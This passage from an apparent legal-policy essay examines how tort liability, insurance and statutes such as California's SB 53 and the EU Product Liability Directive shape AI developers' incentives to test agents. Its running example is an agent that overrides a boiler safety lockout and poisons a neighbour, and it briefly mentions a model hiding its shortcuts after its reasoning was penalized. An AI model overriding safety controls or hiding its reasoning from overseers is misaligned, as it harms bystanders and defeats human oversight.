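Under the first rule, a developer that stays ignorant pays nothing. If it tested, it would spend $2 million and face a 20 percent chance of having to pay for the fix. So it doesn't test, and the victims bear the $10 million.

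Under the second rule, the court treats the developer as knowing what a reasonable test would have revealed. The fix would have prevented four-fifths of the harm, so each victim can argue that it would more likely than not have prevented hers. The developer is therefore liable for the full $50 million if the flaw exists, and testing now saves it $5 million. Society gains only $3 million of that. The other $2 million is the expected harm that remains after the fix, which the victims bear because the developer took reasonable care.

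Strict liability makes the developer pay for the remaining harm too, so its saving from testing is exactly society's $3 million.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes research that agrees with these results. Shavell found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. In a separate paper, he and Louis Kaplow concluded that negligence can reward gathering information too much, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability.

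On paper, American law resembles the second and third rules, because the *Restatement (Third)* presumes that a seller knows whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Under this model, American labs should test. But the model assumes that victims can prove their cases equally well whether or not the developer tested.

### When a bad result costs extra

Suppose that without the developer's test records, victims can recover only a share s of the harm. Suppose also that after a bad result, they recover m times their losses, because jurors who read the transcripts add punitive damages. Under strict liability, testing pays when

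c + q(b + m × h) < s × q × H

Here c is the cost of the test, q the chance of a flaw, b the cost of the fix, h the harm that remains after it, and H the harm from an unfixed flaw. With the numbers above, in millions of dollars, this becomes

5 + 2m < 10s

If victims of an untested agent can still recover full damages, testing no longer saves the developer money once a bad test result multiplies damages by more than 2.5. If there are no punitive damages, testing no longer saves money once the developer can avoid more than 30 percent of what it owes by not testing. Smaller effects can combine to eliminate the saving. If not testing lets the developer avoid a fifth of the damages and a bad result raises them by half, the developer pays $8 million whether or not it tests.

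Under the second rule, a developer that tests and then fixes the flaw should owe nothing for the remaining harm, so in theory testing pays as long as s is above one half. In practice, this rule is probably no safer than strict liability. The plaintiff has to prove carelessness as well as causation, so missing records are likely to hurt her case more. And a jury that has read an alarming transcript may blame the developer even though it fixed the flaw.

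Punitive damages for ignored warnings discourage developers from testing, but they give a developer that has already tested more reason to fix the flaws it found. Fixing a known flaw avoids $40 million of harm, so the fix is worth making if it costs less than that. If damages double when an injury follows a bad test result, the developer has reason to pay up to $80 million for the same fix.

Insurance can also discourage testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that a company that doesn't know its own risk can buy cover at a price based on the average risk, while a company that investigates may learn that its risk is high and its cover will be more expensive. In the example, an untested developer under strict liability could buy full cover for $10 million. A developer that tests has an 80 percent chance of spending $2 million and a 20 percent chance of spending $27 million on the test, the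 fix and its insurance. Testing is cheaper on average, but a small company that couldn't survive a $27 million bill might prefer the certain $10 million.

The model leaves out the commercial reasons for testing. A developer loses customers if its agent fails frequently, and if finding those failures is worth more than $5 million, the developer tests even under the first rule. This is probably why labs tested their models for years before anyone sued them. The commercial incentive is much weaker for rare failures that hurt people who aren't customers, such as a poisoning in the apartment upstairs.

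Liability also works poorly for losses larger than the company can pay. If a developer could cover only a tenth of the losses from a catastrophe, s can't exceed 0.1, however good the victims' evidence is. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the costs of such harms are so extreme that managers tend to disregard them instead of investing in precautions.

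### Choosing ignorance

Chemical makers seem to have faced a low s for decades. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals on the market, and she partly blamed the courts. A plaintiff who gets cancer decades after exposure must produce research linking the chemical to the disease. The manufacturer is in the best position to do this research, and if it does none, usually nobody else does either. If its research finds a danger, it gives plaintiffs the evidence they need. Even an exemplary testing program doesn't reliably protect it from liability. So although the law may formally require testing, in practice it works much like the first rule in the table.

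Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear late and have many possible causes, so it applies less to AI agents that cause immediate injuries, where causation is much easier to prove. In the boiler case, a log records the override, the poisoning came soon afterward, and an expert can rerun the job for far less than a long animal study would cost. Skipping the tests would therefore have protected the developer much less than it protects a chemical company. Chatbot harms are more like chemical harms. A teenager's depression develops over months and can have many causes, so a plaintiff without the company's own research may struggle to show that the product contributed.

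Wagner also distinguishes questions that more testing would answer from those that no practical experiment can answer. In her example of the second kind, a laboratory that wanted to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million would have to feed it to three million animals and keep three million more for comparison. Testing for very rare agent failures would likewise take a very large number of simulations. A duty to test should cover only the questions that testing could answer on a reasonable budget.

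Wagner (2022) later proposed, in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, that liability should make corporations investigate the widespread harms they deliberately don't study. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", under which a court could make a defendant pay for the missing research. That would make ignorance more expensive without making a bad result more damaging to the company. The drawback is that judges would have to decide which studies are worth doing.

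AI companies' executives have been unusually open about danger in general. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," wrote VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column. They reason that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They predict that general counsels will push for less candor, but give no example of a lab's lawyers doing so. They also mention that the labs will surely argue in their defense that they warned people often and took pains to protect them.

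Ramakrishnan expects the fear of tort suits to discourage labs from investigating poorly understood risks and from disclosing what they find. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on the labs to discover those risks. He still defends negligence law, but he thinks it urgently needs regulation alongside it, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

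### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

The most direct evidence of lawyers restricting research comes from Meta. In October 2025, the D.C. Superior Court's order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* stripped privilege from some of the advice Meta's lawyers had given. The order describes four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

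Two of the documents relay advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew about teenage users' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. A third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the litigation risk. The fourth concerns a presentation on harmful content that researchers had planned to give to executives. Judge Yvonne Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove," "block" and "limit." She found only probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on the advice to further a crime, fraud or other misconduct, and said she had not been asked to decide whether it had done so.

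Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and left the privilege in place. *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026) reports that the federal judge did so on the condition that Meta hand over complete versions of the research. The state judge in Los Angeles wrote that the privilege covers advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities" and whether to publish the findings, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote this passage in support of Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026).

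In July, the District of Columbia's highest court left Judge Williams's orders in place, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Meta faced a very demanding test: it could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion. The ruling therefore left the disagreement among the courts unresolved.

The California approach protects research that already exists. In a May order that the Daily Journal reported, a federal magistrate judge made Meta produce the original version of a slide deck but let it withhold the lawyers' messages urging changes. An opponent can then compare the drafts. But if a lawyer advises against starting a study and the company agrees, there are no drafts, and under the Los Angeles ruling the company can keep that advice secret without breaking any discovery rule. This seems a much bigger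 gap than the one the courts have been arguing about.

Plaintiffs suing Meta allege that something like this happened. According to a court filing quoted by Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, Meta called off further work after a study with the research company Nielsen produced negative findings, which Meta attributed to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee allegedly worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Even if the allegations are true, Meta may have stopped the work for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, such as bad publicity.

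The episode is limited evidence about AI labs because it involves one company that people were already suing, and nobody has shown that Meta did less research overall. But other companies will have noticed that Meta's internal research became central evidence against it at the Los Angeles trial.

### The perfection tax

Liability might also discourage developers from setting clear safety goals. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, made this argument in 2026 and called the problem a "perfection tax".

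The *Restatement (Third)* treats a product as malfunctioning when it departs from what its maker evidently intended. This test works well for an airbag, which the maker designs to inflate when its sensors detect particular conditions. If the airbag meets its specification and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. Developers usually state an AI system's safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful answer then departs from what the developer intended and counts as a malfunction, so the developer is strictly liable however careful it was.

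Suppose one boiler agent has a safeguard that stops 990 of 1,000 dangerous overrides a year. The ten that get through violate its developer's stated goal, so on this reading each is a malfunction. A rival agent with no safeguard lets all 1,000 happen, but none violates any goal its developer set, so its victims would have to prove a design defect in the usual way. This disadvantage for developers who set safety goals would presumably extend to testing, because a launch plan with a target of "zero overrides" gives plaintiffs a clearer statement of intent to cite than a plan to "improve the handling of safety controls".

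Geistfeld proposes returning to an older rule, section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. He reads it as making a seller liable when a product performs more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned about an inherent danger expect some risk, so a failure isn't automatically a malfunction.

That would give a lab a good reason to measure and publish its failure rate, since an accurate warning would help protect the lab. But it could also encourage labs to warn about everything. It also doesn't fit the case of the woman upstairs well, because she wasn't the developer's customer and never received a warning.

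The size of the tax in practice depends on whether courts read the *Restatement (Third)* very literally. A judge could instead decide that the developer intended to build a system with a known error rate, not a perfect one. The rival would also face liability for having no safeguard, because the first developer's safeguard is excellent evidence of a reasonable alternative design. Ramakrishnan's proposal for malfunctions carries less of this risk, because the developer can still use its testing record to show that it was careful.

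### How exposure can encourage testing

Manufacturers have a duty to test, so a developer that skips an obvious test can't count on ignorance as a defense. It also gives up its best evidence of reasonable care, which is a particular disadvantage in California, where the defendant may have to justify its design. If the boiler developer hadn't tested the ask-first version, it would have no figures for the delays that it says justified leaving that version out.

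Written warnings can force a company to act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". Once a developer has recorded a danger and outsiders can obtain the record, ignoring the danger becomes very expensive. An engineer who wants a fix can then argue that the company would have to explain a refusal in court. In the model, this effect makes an $80 million fix worth paying for.

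But Casper and colleagues are arguing for laws that require documentation. Where documentation is voluntary, the same exposure gives the company a reason not to write things down. Their argument fits quite well with Wagner's, because exposure makes companies act on the dangers they record, and a legal requirement is needed to make sure they record them.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic about voluntary documentation. It argues that openness about risk management can make AI safer and reduce developers' costs, partly because voluntary standards already carry legal force through negligence law. The savings are uncertain, though, because complying with a standard almost never won a case by itself in Hurwitz and Lu's survey of older cases, and a company that usually follows a demanding policy has documented its own lapse when it doesn't. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that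 courts may treat a company's stated commitments as self-imposed duties. It advises companies to keep policies realistic and carry them out, which is sensible, but a lawyer could also use that advice to argue for weaker promises.

Insurers, like courts, could give developers a reason to test. If an insurer refuses to cover untested agents, a developer can't skip testing and still buy cover at the average price. Insurers can also raise a customer's premium at renewal after bad claims, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle note. Refusing to cover untested agents works only if the insurer can tell a good test from a bad one, because developers will buy the cheapest certificate it accepts.

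### More tests or better tests

The same problem arises in court. The developer in the model could also buy a weak test, which costs $200,000 and finds only one flaw in ten. If judges and juries accept this as reasonable care, the developer's expected cost is $500,000, compared with $5 million for the good test, so it will choose the weak one. The expected harm to other people is then $9.2 million, only slightly less than the $10 million with no testing.

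Strict liability removes this temptation because the developer pays for the flaws that the test misses. The weak test now costs it $9.7 million in total, compared with $7 million for the good one. This advantage of strict liability is easy to overlook in a debate about how much labs test. Under negligence, the good test is better for the developer only if the court recognizes the difference, so the plaintiff's expert has to ask whether the developer's tests could have detected the flaw.

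Even a lab acting in good faith can end up with weak tests. Casper and colleagues cite research that found many benchmarks intended to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A lab can therefore expect its next model to score better on such a benchmark without any safety work. If courts come to treat a particular benchmark as the standard, labs will also have a reason to train for it and neglect problems it doesn't cover.

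Labs may also drop their most informative comparisons. The boiler developer's most damaging document is the one comparing its agent with a safer version, because it proves that the company knew of a remedy. A comparison with a rival's agent is nearly as risky, since a bad result suggests that the developer fell behind industry custom. A cautious lawyer might recommend testing only the version the company has already decided to sell. The engineers would then lose the information they need most, though the system card might list as many tests as before. Moving the sensitive tests under a lawyer's direction has a similar effect if fewer engineers see the results.

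A lab's easiest response to the risk of liability is to word its documents carefully. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice say that lawyers routinely review drafts for language that an opponent might distort, such as one employee's speculation that reads like the company's conclusion. They cite a guide called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Some of this advice improves accuracy, because a tester who writes "this is negligence" is making a legal judgment that she isn't qualified to make.

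Fear of liability can affect how a company records safety problems, and General Motors is an extreme case. In 2014, after the company's long delay in recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, the US car-safety regulator published slides from a 2008 GM presentation. The slides advised employees to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design" and to avoid a long list of words, including "deathtrap" and "Kevorkianesque". A lawyer GM hired to investigate found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want any.

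Vague language can hide a danger from colleagues as well as from plaintiffs. Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which led the model to hide more of its shortcuts. People who learn that candid memos cause trouble may also hide more. A lab manager deciding on a release could then read "occasional deviations from expected tool use" and never learn that the agent overrode a boiler lockout four times.

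### Evidence from other industries and from the labs

There is no good study of whether liability makes AI labs test more or less, and older research helps little. Wagner wrote in 1997 that nobody appeared to have measured how liability rules affect safety testing for harms that take years to appear. Her 80 percent figure shows that companies had done little testing, but it doesn't show that lawsuits were the reason, and she also blames weak markets and weak regulation.

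The closest general evidence is about research spending. In 1993 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that American manufacturers with higher liability costs tended to spend more on product research, but that the effect reversed when those costs were very high. This fits the model, in which exposure to liability encourages testing up to a point, although product research covers much more than safety testing.

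Hospitals have long debated this question, and there is some reason to doubt doctors' frequent claim that they hide mistakes because they fear lawsuits. In 2006, Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 doctors in the United States and Canada and found similar attitudes toward telling patients about errors, although malpractice suits are less of a threat in Canada. In 2012, the US health department's inspector general reported that hospitals' internal systems captured only about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients, mainly because staff hadn't thought of the events as reportable, a problem that legal protection wouldn't fix.

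Admitting errors may also cost less than lawyers expect. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, according to a 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The result may also not carry over to AI developers, because patients have a relationship with their hospital and may forgive it after an honest apology, while a person injured by an AI agent may have no relationship with its developer.

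Insurance makes the medical evidence harder to apply to labs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies showing that malpractice victims typically recover no more than the policy limit and that doctors rarely pay anything themselves. If doctors hide errors, it may be more to protect their reputations than their savings. A lab, by contrast, may have no insurance for a punitive award.

The GM slides are good evidence that fear of litigation affected how employees wrote. They don't show whether GM ran fewer tests, and there seems to be no solid evidence on whether carmakers in general did.

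AI labs' disclosures offer some clues. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual rating of developers led by researchers at Stanford, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, while lawsuits were increasing. But the index also changed its questions and added several secretive companies, and it covers many things besides safety tests, such as training data. Labs have other reasons for secrecy too, above all competition.

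Secrecy also started before most of the lawsuits. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, which they attribute to public relations concerns.

However, labs disclosed a lot in 2026 that was bound to hurt them in court. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack after 15 states had told it to preserve its records. Anthropic reported its agents' unintended actions on government websites. OpenAI had less choice than Anthropic, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and a company in that position may prefer to give its own account. Still, both reports were far more detailed than they would have been if the risk of liability reliably kept labs from disclosing problems.

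Nobody can count the incidents that labs have not disclosed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites two incidents that became public after the Hugging Face attack as examples of the risk of underreporting. One involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May 2026, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

Better evidence will be hard to get. Researchers usually study liability by comparing states that changed their laws with states that didn't, but a frontier lab builds one model and sells it everywhere, so it faces all of those laws at once. A study would need the labs' internal records, including records of proposed tests that the company decided not to run. Current lawsuits may reveal some of those records.

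## Laws that give testing a fixed legal effect

A legislature can order a lab to publish its test records without waiting for lawsuits to reveal them. It can also decide the legal effect of testing in advance, for example by protecting developers that pass an approved test, or by letting courts presume against a developer that can't produce its records. So far, American states have mostly chosen to require publication, while the European Union has changed the rules of proof.

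### Disclosure laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires a developer of such a model with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card.

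The law doesn't prescribe any particular test or pass mark. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The boiler developer therefore wouldn't have to disclose its 50 simulated jobs. But it might have to report the accident, because developers must tell the state within 15 days about a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control of a frontier model that injures even one person. The law doesn't define loss of control. The developer would presumably argue that an agent that overrides a lockout to get the heating back on is doing its job badly, not escaping control.

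Two details of SB 53 could help plaintiffs. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the law does not stop a plaintiff from requesting the developer's own copy in discovery. Developers may also redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act resembles SB 53 but lets a new state office write further rules, so New York's requirements for evaluations could eventually become more specific. Illinois then became the third state with such a law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's bill originally required audits too, but that requirement was dropped from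 the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The penalties and dates in the table come from SB 53 itself, Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

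| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; reports and audits from 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

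The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough for the law to cover it fully. The audits may matter more to plaintiffs than the fines, because an auditor's report would be an outsider's account of a lab's safety practices, and the lab would have trouble claiming privilege over a document the law required it to obtain.

### Violations in private lawsuits

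None of the three laws lets an injured person sue for a violation, but a violation can still help her in a negligence case. By its terms, SB 53 doesn't "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Under existing California law, the jury presumes that the defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the legislature wrote the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury.

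The woman upstairs would struggle to meet these conditions. The legislature was mainly worried about disasters, and she was the only person hurt. Failing to publish a summary rarely injures anyone directly. She would have a stronger argument if the developer breached its own framework by leaving out a required safeguard, because that omission may have caused the harm. Even without the presumption, she could offer the breach as ordinary evidence of carelessness, as she could with a breach of any internal policy.

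A customer that lost money might also be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs base a claim on a violation of another statute. A developer would object that the legislature left enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general. The customer could answer that the text reserves only the civil penalties for the attorney general.

SB 53 may also help plaintiffs prove an industry custom. In its findings, the legislature declared that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework "an industry best practice". A plaintiff could quote this finding against a developer that has no framework. The finding would do much less to prove that any particular test is customary.

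### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 got its first public test within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

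OpenAI replied that it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI judged that the model lacked such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the opinion of its own experts, but conceded that it has no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

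Whether a legal duty applied therefore depended on an evaluation that the company that would bear the duty had designed and interpreted. The Midas Project's stronger argument may be that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. SB 53 excuses a developer's false statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so OpenAI wouldn't have a complete defense if it sincerely misread its own rule.

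The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. Whichever reading is right, other labs could respond to the episode by writing frameworks that promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A lab that chooses an undemanding plan can easily comply. Labs have some reason to promise more, because they must publish their plans and customers and critics can see how little those plans promise, but I expect lawyers will usually persuade labs to write "may" instead of "will".

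### Safe harbors and presumptions

A legislature can reward good conduct with protection from lawsuits instead of punishing bad conduct. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. The legislature didn't pass the bill that year.

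Illinois considered a broader liability shield in 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements would also have satisfied the publication conditions. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported that OpenAI supported the bill and that critics called it unusually permissive. On May 22 the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, where it appears to have stalled.

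Under SB 3444, a developer can qualify for protection by publishing documents, even if the test results in them are poor. The bill could also discourage testing. A developer is reckless if it consciously disregards a serious danger, so a lab that finds a danger and releases the model anyway is more likely to lose its immunity than a lab that never looked for one.

Michigan has used a milder version for ordinary products since 1996. A manufacturer is presumed not liable if the relevant part of the product met a government safety standard relevant to the accident. The plaintiff can rebut the presumption, and it doesn't apply if the manufacturer actually knew that the product was defective and likely to cause the injury, and willfully disregarded that knowledge. The boiler developer would get little from this law today, because no agency has issued a standard for agents that control boilers.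 If one did, the four overrides would be the plaintiff's main evidence that the developer knew about the defect and should lose the presumption.

An objection to all such laws is that a developer could gain immunity by passing a weak test. Developers would choose the cheapest certifier, and certifiers that depend on developers for their income would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

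Supporters can reply that the state would license the certifiers and could shut down a lenient one. The protection can also be conditional. Texas has a presumption like Michigan's for products that meet mandatory federal standards, but a plaintiff can defeat it by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. Exceptions like these address much of the objection, but they also bring back the dispute between experts that a safe harbor is supposed to avoid.

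Supervising certifiers is hard when the harm is rare. A state can notice that agents that one certifier approved delete customers' files every week, but it can't easily compare two certifiers if none of the agents they approved has poisoned anyone yet. For rare harms, a presumption that the plaintiff can rebut seems much safer than immunity.

### Product liability statutes

The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. The bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. Its text, *S. 2937* (U.S. Senate, 2025), closely follows the *Restatement (Third)* and would require a plaintiff who alleges a defective design to prove a reasonable alternative design.

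A plaintiff wouldn't have to show an alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill doesn't define. An agent with unlimited power over gas valves and no safeguards might qualify. A plaintiff might also avoid the requirement by using the bill's separate strict-liability claim for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition. She could argue that this claim needs no alternative because the clause requiring one refers to the bill's claim for careless design. Defendants would say that this reading makes the clause pointless.

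The bill also adopts the Restatement's rule on safety statutes and regulations, so violating one would prove a defect. Complying with one, for example by passing a required test, would give a lab some evidence against a defect but not immunity. The bill would affect testing mainly by making comparisons between designs even more valuable to plaintiffs, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to discourage such comparisons.

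The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that deals with testing much more directly. It has no legal force unless a state adopts it. The text by Tsalidis, in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would declare frontier models to be products even when a company supplies them as a service. In deciding whether a model is defective, the court would have to consider whether testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence". Relevant points include:

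- whether red-teamers had enough time, expertise and access to find foreseeable failures;
- whether the developer tested human control under realistic conditions and not only in a sandbox;
- whether it kept records of its results and of any decision to release the model despite known risks;
- whether it tested again after a significant change.

The bill lists human control as a separate factor, which addresses the concern about building managers who approve everything. A model could still be defective if its approval step exists on paper but is impractical to use.

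Making the quality of testing part of the definition of a defect would be a large change in a state like Pennsylvania, whose courts try to keep the manufacturer's conduct out of strict-liability cases. It could also have the odd result that an untested agent is legally defective while an identical, tested agent is not. The bill limits this effect by making testing one factor among several.

The record-keeping rule may affect labs more. Developers would have to keep evaluation results, red-team results and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce these records, a court could infer that they were unfavorable. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, this makes it less profitable not to test, because victims of an untested agent would recover more of their losses. The rule might be less effective in federal court, where judges can draw such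 an inference from lost electronic records only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes only the defense that the AI acted autonomously, and it gives developers no new duty to test. A developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. An evaluation can therefore help a developer if it shows that careful testers looked for a failure and couldn't have found it.

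### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care for AI developers. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as reasonable. If the law left that open, a government department would decide what a test proves, instead of a jury. The department would at least have specialists and could order its own tests.

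Other senators proposed disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wanted more than that. Its letter, published by ARI (2026), called for independent audits and argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

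The proposal that deals most directly with agents came from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy at the start of October. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the federal computer-crime law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking by its agent and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack. Labs already test for this ability. A high score would be strong evidence that the developer knew, and because the standard includes "should have known", a lab couldn't avoid liability by dropping the test. The dispute would then be about whether the lab's precautions were reasonable.

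At a Senate hearing the day before, the law professor Paul Ohm had recommended letting victims of such attacks sue, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help the woman upstairs, because she never dealt with the developer.

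### Federal preemption

Congress can override state law (preemption), but by early December 2026 it had not done so for AI. President Trump warned states in December 2025 against regulating AI, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that Illinois and other states were doing so anyway. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The group is right that a president can't repeal a state statute by order, but a federal agency with authority from Congress can sometimes displace one through regulation.

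Several federal bills would affect state AI laws. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte drafted a bill in June that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Senate negotiators were also considering a ban on enforcing state laws about certain AI risks. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, leaving states free to adopt stronger protections.

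The wording of a federal ban on state rules matters a great deal to injured people, because most of the law in their cases comes from state judges, not statutes. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence and strict-liability claims over a device that regulators had approved. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not block an injury suit. An AI bill worded like the medical device law could give developers who pass a federal test something close to immunity, even if it never used the term "safe harbor".

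### The EU's product liability directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

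If the boiler accident happened in an EU country, the injured woman wouldn't have to propose a safer design to win. She could still use the ask-first version to show what safety people can expect. Pointing to a better model wouldn't be enough, though, since under the directive a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists.

Many European courts have no equivalent of American discovery, so the directive creates a limited version. Once the woman presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form. The woman would have an obvious reason to request the records of the 50 simulated jobs.

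The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

1. The developer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the injury, if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the plaintiff shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions, and its safety evaluations may be its best evidence.

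The first presumption penalizes a developer for withholding test results but not for failing to test, because a developer can disclose only what it has. The model bill's duty to keep records closes this gap more directly. In Europe, developers have an incentive to test mainly because they need evidence to rebut the other presumptions.

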